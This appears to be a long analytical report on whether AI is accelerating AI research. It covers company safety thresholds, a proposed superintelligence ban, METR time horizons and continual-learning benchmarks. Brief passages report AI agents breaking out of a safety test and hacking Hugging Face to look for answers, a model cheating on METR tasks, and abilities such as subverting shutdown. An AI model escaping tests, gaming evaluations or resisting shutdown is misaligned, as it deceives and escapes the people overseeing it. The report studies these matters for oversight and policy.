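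Tadepalli infers this from Anthropic's incentives, not from measured growth in its research computing. How to divide the credit between AI and the extra chips also depends on the question. The chips were worth having because AI could supply more ideas and code to test, so without AI they might have contributed much less. But Tadepalli's division is more useful for judging whether progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips.

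His correction changes the forecasts a lot. With AI responsible for 44% of the acceleration, its contribution falls from 1.7 to about 1.4. If METR's figure for all developers is also the better measure of how much progress has sped up, AI's contribution is about 1.2. That is close to what Greenblatt expected before the assessment, and would hardly have surprised the AI Futures Project.

### Evidence from other companies

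No other company had published an assessment like Anthropic's by early December 2026. The closest evidence from OpenAI is the modest rise in experiments per researcher mentioned earlier, which may partly reflect a shortage of chips.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) looked at publicly available models instead. It found that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly, and that the improvement is getting harder to measure. Tests like these can compare companies on the same tasks, which Anthropic's staff surveys and code counts can't. But they measure what models can do, and if a company's researchers are already waiting for chips, a much better model might not speed up their progress much.

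## Thresholds in company policy and proposed law

Estimates like METR's matter more when a company or a government has said in advance how it will respond to them. A marker becomes a rule once someone sets a level, chooses how to measure it, decides who will judge whether it has been reached, and attaches a consequence. For example, the rule "stop training larger models once AI doubles the pace of AI research" has a level and a consequence, but it doesn't give a baseline or say who decides, so two people could apply it to the same company and disagree.

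Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary safety policy with thresholds for AI that speeds up or automates AI research. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, such policies served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

### The three companies' thresholds

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic meets its threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" overall AI capabilities to improve at double the usual rate. It must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, so that the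 trend looks likely to accelerate further. A doubling that came from hiring more people or buying more chips would not count.

Anthropic's baselines are the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. In its example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling refers to the rate of progress rather than to labour uplift, so it means fitting two such years into one, for a factor of 81.

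The two baselines can give different answers. Suppose good ideas are running out, and progress without AI would have fallen to half its old pace. If AI restores the old pace, progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic revised the threshold in July to exclude this case, because such a trend might continue without accelerating. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of rapid recursive self-improvement, but admits that it has struggled to find a way to measure this.

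The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps each of OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that a new version was on the way, but OpenAI was still using the 2025 version two weeks later.

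Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels for machine-learning research. In version 3.0, from September 2025, AI reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the second when it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. Version 3.1, from April 2026, puts these levels in the same section as misalignment, the risk that AI pursues goals its developers did not intend.

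| Threshold | What the company measures | Level | Observed or expected | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: replacement | Whether AI could replace its research staff | All research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | A judgement of what AI could do | Outside review of heavily redacted risk reports; delay in some competitive situations |
| Anthropic: acceleration | Pace of progress in overall capabilities | Twice both baselines | Either | The same |
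| OpenAI: High | Help given to its researchers | A very good mid-career assistant for each, compared with 2024 | A judgement of present help | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI: Critical | Research ability, or time between model generations | Superhuman scientist, or a fifth of the 2024 time | Ability judged; pace observed for several months | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Pace of AI progress | "Substantially" faster, with no number | Observed | Security measures; safeguards on releases and large internal uses |
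| Google DeepMind: automation | Whether AI could do a research team's work | Any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | A judgement of what AI could do | The same |

OpenAI's test of pace would take effect very late. If the company waited four months to confirm that a fivefold speed-up had lasted, it would make twenty months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the rule applied. The alternative test, a superhuman research scientist, requires no waiting but is hard to apply. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, objects that OpenAI has not explained how such a scientist would differ from systems that are already superhuman at narrow tasks. It adds that self-improvement was the only risk category for which OpenAI named no outside evaluators when it released GPT-5.5, compared with two for biology and three for cybersecurity.

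OpenAI's lower level gives an earlier warning. According to the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, this level is not too high, because models below it aren't frightening in this respect. The intern-level system that OpenAI announced in September 2026 was probably at or near it.

Google DeepMind's acceleration level is the hardest to apply, because managers could disagree about whether a "substantial" speed-up means 30% or a tripling. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. But in its announcement of version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safeguards to large internal deployments of AI that is advanced at machine-learning research. A rule that applied only to releases would miss a company that automated its research without releasing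 anything.

### Anthropic's path to the threshold

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher was a dramatic acceleration. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of its policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic says earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

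The rewrite also weakened the consequences of crossing a threshold. Under the original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its reason is that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

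Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In the February report, it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. It had also counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey.

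The August report covered the period up to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on it, says Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction because models had saturated the company's best task-based tests. Anthropic's report put more weight on the pace of research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

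The private version was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read this version, calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

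On 5 November METR published its estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had about doubled. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator in late October. In an amendment to the filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

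METR's figures help explain that distinction. Its central estimate from benchmark scores put progress at 1.9 times its earlier pace. METR attributed most, but not all, of the increase to AI, so the speed-up over what Anthropic would have achieved without AI was less than 1.9 times. On these estimates, Anthropic had not yet met its threshold on observed progress alone. But the pace was already close to double and AI was still improving, so it needed only a modest further speed-up to expect a doubling.

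### What the declaration changed

Anthropic could keep training and selling models after meeting the threshold, but its policy requires it to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at this level can make such an argument, it must match their protections or delay until it does.

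Neither situation clearly applied in November. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published that September, listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, so Anthropic could hardly be sure that nobody else was close. To establish that every competitor had strong protections, Anthropic would have needed the kind of evidence that companies keep private.

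The main new duty was outside review. When a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, Anthropic must show an almost complete version to reviewers with no financial interest in the company. It asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. METR had already been reviewing these reports, so the declaration made a voluntary practice compulsory. Other measures in the plan had also begun earlier, including Anthropic's ambitious research projects on security, which it had launched by April.

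It isn't clear when the new duty starts, since the threshold describes the pace of a whole company while the duties depend on particular models. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold, but in November the company pointed to future models. It could argue that none of its existing models was highly capable and that compulsory review would begin only with a later one. The next risk report, due by mid-February 2027, should show how Anthropic interprets the duty.

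### Deciding close to the line

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, which for METR's October estimate ran from about 1.3 to 3. A company whose estimate is just below the threshold may therefore well be above it. "Not yet by a factor of 2" fairly summarized Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could easily think it meant the company was confident it was below the threshold.

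A rule can deal with uncertainty by specifying whether someone must prove that a threshold has been crossed or that it hasn't. Anthropic's 2024 policy required the company to make an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from the thresholds. Under its current policy, the research threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is. OpenAI took the more cautious approach when Astra turned out to be very good at hacking, and announced that it could not "rule out" Critical abilities. By that standard, Anthropic would have had to treat its research threshold as crossed in August, because it privately thought a doubling was plausible.

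OpenAI's experience also shows that the most serious rating need not stop a release. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and described the stronger safeguards under which the company would release it. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. That is a real constraint, though a much weaker one than a ban.

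### Who judges, and on what evidence

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, co-founder Sam McCandlish, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a trust that helps govern the company hear about the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that others already pose.

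Anthropic has a large stake in whether the threshold has been crossed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share-sale document as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The company could therefore be inclined to announce the threshold early, which might impress investors, or late, which would delay scrutiny.

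In August, Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a leading company's model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. If a model was obviously risky but had not technically crossed the threshold, he expected the company to act as if it had. The first prediction does not fit what happened in November well, because Anthropic declared its threshold met even though it had narrowed that threshold four months earlier. But Anthropic had already weakened the consequences of meeting the threshold in February, so the declaration committed the company to much less.

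Most of the evidence remains private. According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's assessment harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious because some of the best evidence that AI is speeding up research may also describe how to do it, and publishing that could bring on the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

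Letting reviewers see material the public can't is a reasonable compromise, but the policy requires full outside review only after Anthropic has concluded that a model crossed the threshold. An outsider could help most before then, while the question is still open. The trust can request a review at any time, but it doesn't have to. METR's reading of the August report shows the value of earlier review, since only someone with the private version could have pointed out how close the estimate was to 2.

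### Acting on an expected speed-up

Counting expected progress is the best feature of Anthropic's rule. Better security and monitoring take months to build, and a company can confirm a doubling in the rate of progress only after it has lasted for some time. If the company waits for confirmation, it will still be building these protections while its models improve at twice the old rate. Forecasting the doubling gives it time to prepare, provided that it is required to act on the forecast.

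The drawback is that outsiders can't easily show that a forecast was wrong, and it is even harder to show that a company should have made one earlier. In August, Anthropic privately estimated a speed-up of just under 2, and its models were still improving. The public evidence doesn't show why it did not already expect to reach 2. It may have expected progress to slow, or changed its mind as newer models arrived. The rule would be easier to check if Anthropic published its probability of a doubling within the next six months with each risk report, and stated in advance what probability counts as expecting one.

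### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Company policies bind only the companies that adopt them, and those companies can rewrite them. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would give the decision to the American government. By early December it had not become law. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that equals or surpasses people's mental abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

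The bill would ban such systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". These consequences are far heavier than anything in the company policies, but the threshold that triggers them is much vaguer. The summary does not specify which humans AI has to match or how broad the range of tasks must be. The chatbots of 2026 probably qualify if the comparison is with an average adult, but they may not if it is with the best expert in every field.

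The bill also covers dangerous abilities that an AI could have without being superintelligent. The sponsors' examples include subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. According to their summary, the agency would supervise the removal of such abilities. But a statement from Sanders' office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*, lists systems with these abilities among those the bill would outlaw. It is therefore unclear whether a developer would have to repair such a system or would already have broken the law by building it.

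In November the magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise existing AI. An example from the bill's sponsors supports this objection. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), their announcement mentioned an attack on the company Hugging Face. More than a thousand of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a safety test and hacked the company to look for answers to their assignment. AI that could carry out unauthorised cyberattacks therefore already existed when the bill was written.

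Supporters could reply that this is intentional, because a pause is meant to apply to systems that are already dangerous. That is a good argument for regulating present AI but a weaker one for prison sentences, because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Clear tests before and during training would help, and the new agency would presumably set them as one of its first tasks.

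Neither of the sponsors' definitions of superintelligence includes self-improvement. A Superhuman AI Researcher with few other skills might fall outside both, even though it could start a takeoff. Reason reported in November that Casar had made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The ban's effect would depend on how it defined recursive self-improvement. If the term covers any AI that helps to train its successor, every leading company would be breaking the law. If it requires full autonomy, as Anthropic's definition does, a company could legally automate nearly all its research as long as one person remained involved.

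## Agents that work for days, remember and learn from what they did

If a law depends on whether a person remains involved in AI research, it matters how long AI can work without one. Schmidt's milestones included agents with memory, and many people expect such "persistent agents" to appear shortly before takeoff. The term combines three separate abilities: doing a long task without help, keeping a record of it, and using that record to improve.

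Suppose an agent has to load a supplier's price list into an online shop every month. On its first attempt it lists a $20 kettle at $2,000, because this supplier gives its prices in cents. An agent that could work for a long time but remembered nothing might load thousands of products overnight and make the same mistake a month later. If it also kept a record, it could describe the mistake and still repeat it. It would have learned from the mistake only if the record changed how it loaded the next list.

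### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work AI can do without help. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines each task's length as the average time taken by those who succeed. Each AI agent tries every task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. An 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter, because the predicted chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

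A horizon therefore measures how hard a task an agent can complete, not how long it can keep working. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they can complete, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon may never have worked for 16 hours. Doing many short tasks doesn't lengthen the horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. Such tasks test memory, but only within a single attempt.

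A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would not have helped with many of its failures.

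Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. A year later OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure. It attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to recover from mistakes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the later figures from METR's data:

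| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

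METR reported the last result as "at least 16 hours". The increase from 4 minutes to 16 hours is nearly eight doublings in about two years.

The pace looks slower at higher reliability. Opus 4.6 had twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon. The 80% figure is more useful to a manager deciding how much work to hand over unchecked, although the model would still fail about one in five tasks of that length.

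### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks to 228, of which 31 take people eight hours or longer. Only 5 take 16 hours or longer, so the estimate for Mythos Preview depends heavily on a few tasks. For many of the longest tasks, METR had to estimate how long a person would need.

With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis have a larger effect on the estimates. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. It lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

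Cheating can affect the measured time horizon even more. METR could not give a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. In an earlier review of tasks longer than eight hours, METR rejected at least 16% of the runs that had been scored as successes.

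The growth rate of METR's time horizons is much better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data without treating the human times as exact. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which is the one untested problem that could change the doubling time.

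A change in the doubling time is therefore a better marker than the date on which AI passes some number of hours. The doubling time has been getting shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. This is real acceleration, but AI's work on AI may not have caused it. Over the same period, companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, and METR's tasks are of this type.

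### From 16 hours to a working week

If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, it reaches 128 hours after a year, a little over three working weeks. At the older pace of doubling every seven months, it reaches about 52 hours. The starting point matters even more than the pace, since with four-month doublings the two ends of the interval for Mythos Preview lead to 68 hours and 440 hours.

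METR's November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra came out about five months after Mythos Preview, long enough for 16 hours to grow to 38 at the faster pace or 26 at the slower one. A working week therefore fits the faster pace, although METR had changed the tasks.

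Forecasters had not expected this so soon. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls her January guess that the time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 40. One AI researcher in the interview study mentioned earlier had suggested a 40-hour horizon as the marker. By METR's measure, AI reached it, or came very close, in autumn 2026.

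AI still could not replace a researcher for a week. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tried six models on real work from its own office, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, it saw a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

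This gap exists mainly because METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. A person who attempts one has never seen the project before, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would be faster. Much of an experienced employee's value comes from what they have learned on the job, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

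### Whether any horizon is long enough

The AI Futures Project once called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*). Lifland and colleagues now doubt that any finite time horizon corresponds to the project's Automated Coder milestone.

An AI that succeeded on most coding tasks, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, because its success rate would never fall to 50%. An Automated Coder might need to be that good, or it might need less, because a company could split long projects into shorter tasks. An AI could also have a horizon of a year on self-contained tasks and still be unable to work with colleagues on a messy codebase.

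The required horizon also makes the forecast very sensitive to the shape of the trend. Kokotajlo estimates that the required horizon is one year, or about 2,000 working hours, at 80% reliability. In METR's data the 80% horizon is roughly four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours can do tasks of perhaps 4 to 10 hours at 80%. It needs eight or nine more doublings, which take about two and a half years at 3.6 months each. But if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, nine doublings take 22 months, and the horizon grows without limit within three years.

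People disagree strongly about whether the trend will bend upwards like this, and measurements so far can't settle it. But the group's forecasts based on horizons, coding uplift and company revenue gave fairly similar dates for the Automated Coder in August, which made its members slightly more confident in all three.

### Where an agent can keep what it learns

An agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which runs the model's commands and stores its files. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, describes learning in either part with one formula:

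(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds, and s is everything the agent keeps outside the model, including its notes and saved programs. After an experience e, the update procedure U changes θ, s or both. If the weights are frozen, only s can change.

The simplest place to keep experience is the context window, the text that a model can take in at one time. If the price-list agent tries again in the same session, the failed attempt and the complaint about the $2,000 kettle are still in the window, so the model can divide the prices by 100. This needs no special memory system, but it stops working when the session ends. A long session can also outgrow the window. The software may then replace the earlier text with a summary, which could easily leave out the line about cents.

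Written notes survive the end of a session. The agent might save "this supplier's prices are in cents", and next month the software can put the note back into the context window or search for it when the agent opens the price list. This works only if the agent draws the right lesson. If it writes "divide all prices by 100", it will fix one supplier's prices and make the other suppliers' prices wrong. The search may also miss a note that uses different words, and a note that was correct in March will cause a new mistake if the supplier switches to dollars in April. Some skills, such as sensing when a price looks wrong, are hard to write down.

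If a lesson is stored in the model's weights, the agent doesn't have to look it up. Developers could train the model on records of the agent's work until it handled such price lists correctly without a reminder. But the same weights store everything else the model knows, and researchers found as early as 1989 that training a neural network on new material could overwrite what it had learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. One bad price list also gives the model very little to learn from, and a wrong lesson is much harder to find and remove from billions of weights than from a page of notes.

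None of this is necessarily recursive self-improvement, because an agent could accumulate facts and skills for years without getting better at learning. It gains a fact when it remembers one supplier's prices, and a more general skill when it starts to check the units in every new price list. *Continual Learning Exam* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for lasting changes to how later improvements come about, such as a better method of deciding which lessons to save.

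### Testing whether memory improves an agent's work

A high score on the tenth job doesn't show that an agent learned from the first nine, because it might have been good at the job from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running each agent twice. In one run it keeps its experience, and in the other it starts afresh for every problem. They then calculate:

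gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent's average score is 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, memory has produced a quarter of the possible improvement.

The benchmark has six tasks, each a series of related problems. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and scores higher if it needs fewer searches. The database contains much the same trap as the price list, because some prices are in cents and others in dollars. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

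The best agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept its whole history in the context window, had a gain of 25.4%:

| Where the agent kept its experience | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 25.4% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Notes it wrote and updated itself | 18.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| History that a coding agent shortened as it grew | 23.9% | 14.6% | Not tested |
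| Facts that software extracted and searched | Not tested | 20.2% | Not tested |
| A playbook updated after each problem | Not tested | 8.6% | Not tested |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems, which slightly overstates their results. With GPT-5.4, the system that extracted and searched for facts did just as well as the full history. With Gemini, notes did slightly better, though within the margin of error. The series were also only tens of problems long, which favours keeping everything, whereas an agent that worked for a year might have to summarise.

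The agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback that their answers were wrong. The best agent clearly learned in sales forecasting and in mapping radio transmitters, but it learned almost nothing from working repeatedly in the same codebase, which is the closest of the six tasks to AI research. More capable models did not always learn more. Claude Opus 4.7 had a gain of 19.5%, less than the older and less capable Sonnet 4.6.

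*Continual Learning Exam* tested newer models in October on 120 jobs across 89 professional roles. Each job has five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass each one to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the jobs.

These scores sound worse than they are because an agent that fails one assignment can't attempt the rest of the job. An agent that passed about 75% of the assignments it reached would finish all five in 23% of jobs and pass 45% of the assignments overall, close to the real result. The scores also don't separate learning from ability, since an agent that was already excellent at every assignment would do well without learning anything.

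The researchers also compared agents that had one attempt at each assignment with agents that got feedback after a failure and could try once more. This setup is almost identical to the price-list example. The second attempt raised the share of assignments passed by a median of only 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems, and some of that gain probably came from the extra try rather than the feedback. So even when agents were told precisely what was wrong with their work, they usually failed to fix all of it.

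Neither benchmark tested changes to the weights. Jessy Lin and colleagues did so in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They taught a model new facts, then tested it on general knowledge it already had. Its score on the old material fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights, by 71% with a common method that trains a small set of added weights, and by 11% with their own method, which changes only the parts of a special memory layer most relevant to the new fact. Forgetting may therefore be solvable, at least for facts. The experiment did not test judgement, which learning a job also involves.

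### The AAI scale and its coefficient κ

In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (November 2025) tries to combine persistence, learning and self-improvement in one measure. He borrows the idea from a scale that ranks civilisations by their energy use. His Autonomous AI (AAI) scale runs from AAI-0, a fixed script, through AAI-3, which he calls "baby AGI", to AAI-4, full artificial general intelligence, and he adds AAI-5 for superintelligence.

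An agent gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination with other agents, physical action, accuracy of its picture of the world, and economic output. Half of the memory score is for retention, or how slowly the agent forgets, and half is for how often it retrieves the right item. If the minimum acceptable half-life for memories is 30 days, an agent with a 30-day half-life scores 0.37 for retention and one with a 60-day half-life scores 0.61.

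The price-list agent could get full marks for memory and still repeat its mistake. The self-revision axis covers this gap by measuring whether an agent's changes to itself improve its results. Suppose an agent changes its own search method, and its score on a hidden test rises from 0.78 to 0.84. Over the same period, a frozen copy's score rises from 0.78 to 0.80, perhaps because the test has become easier. Chojecki credits the change with the difference, 0.04, and reduces that credit if people helped to propose, make or check it. The comparison with a frozen copy is the most useful part of the proposal, and companies could adopt it without the rest of the scale.

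The self-improvement coefficient, κ, is the rise in the agent's combined score, C, for each unit of resources spent, R:

κ = dC/dR

If $1,000 of computing raises the combined score from 0.50 to 0.51, κ is 0.01 per $1,000. To reach AAI-2, an agent must keep κ above zero for a week in at least one field. It must also keep at least 80% of its original score for a week, without human repairs, while the websites and software it uses change. To reach AAI-3, an agent must have a κ above a fixed level in several fields and remember a project for at least 30 days.

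A positive κ is weak evidence of takeoff, because even a program whose improvements shrink and soon stop has a positive κ until they do. Whether the gains accelerate depends on whether κ grows and on how quickly the agent can obtain more resources. Chojecki defines a measure of whether κ is growing, but the standard requirements for AAI-3 and AAI-4 don't include it. κ also doesn't show who made the improvement, so it needs something like the frozen-copy comparison alongside it.

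He also proves that an AAI-3 agent will reach AAI-5 in a finite time. The proof assumes that the agent's rate of self-improvement keeps rising towards a maximum, and that every ability still below its threshold keeps improving at some minimum rate. These assumptions rule out the diminishing returns that might prevent a takeoff, so the theorem can't help predict whether one will happen.

Chojecki acknowledges that he tested the scale only in simulations with synthetic numbers, and he only outlines the benchmark that a real test would need. In the simulation, an imaginary self-improving agent has a κ of 0.007, and a team of agents with a coordinator has 0.012. The combined score is a geometric mean, so a zero on any axis should make it zero, but an imaginary agent with no self-revision gets 0.40. The scale is a useful list of things to measure, but it provides no evidence about how close AI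 is to any of its levels.

### Is continual learning the missing piece?

In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, published in June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel argued that the lack of continual learning, meaning improvement on the job without a new training run organised by people, was a serious obstacle to AI doing most office work. He compared relying on written notes to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom has to leave after playing one note badly. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the instructions and tries to play. Patel argued that nobody would learn to play well this way, however good the instructions became. He thought it would take until about 2032 for AI to learn on the job as easily as a person does.

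David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a related argument that spring in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expected human data to limit what AI could learn. To get past that limit, agents would have to learn mostly from their own actions over months or years, rewarded for real results rather than people's opinions of their answers. Their claim is broader than Patel's because an agent can learn from experience before anyone uses it, as AlphaGo Zero did. An AI company could therefore follow much of their advice during training and still release a model that never learned on the job.

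The opposing view, close to one that Schmidt reported in 2025, is that long context windows and good notes will be enough. Agents have an advantage over Patel's saxophone students, because a million copies of an agent can read the same note as soon as one of them writes it. Companies also already train new models every few months. If they include records of what their agents did in the training data, the next model can learn from all that work at once, even though each agent's weights stay frozen while it works.

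The benchmarks support Patel's description of the problem. Agents in 2026 did learn from their history, but they captured at most about a quarter of the possible gain over tens of problems, and they persisted in early mistakes. The evidence for his conclusion is weaker, because METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled that same year. Agents that learn poorly on the job can evidently speed up AI research a good deal while people still choose most of what to do.

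Patel has since shortened his timelines a lot, and Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. He could still think that continual learning is essential, since AI that does research might solve it. The remaining disagreement is about whether AI needs continual learning before it can run the whole research loop alone. Research is a demanding test because a scientist's judgement comes largely from years of seeing which ideas failed, and a list of failed ideas may not convey that judgement.

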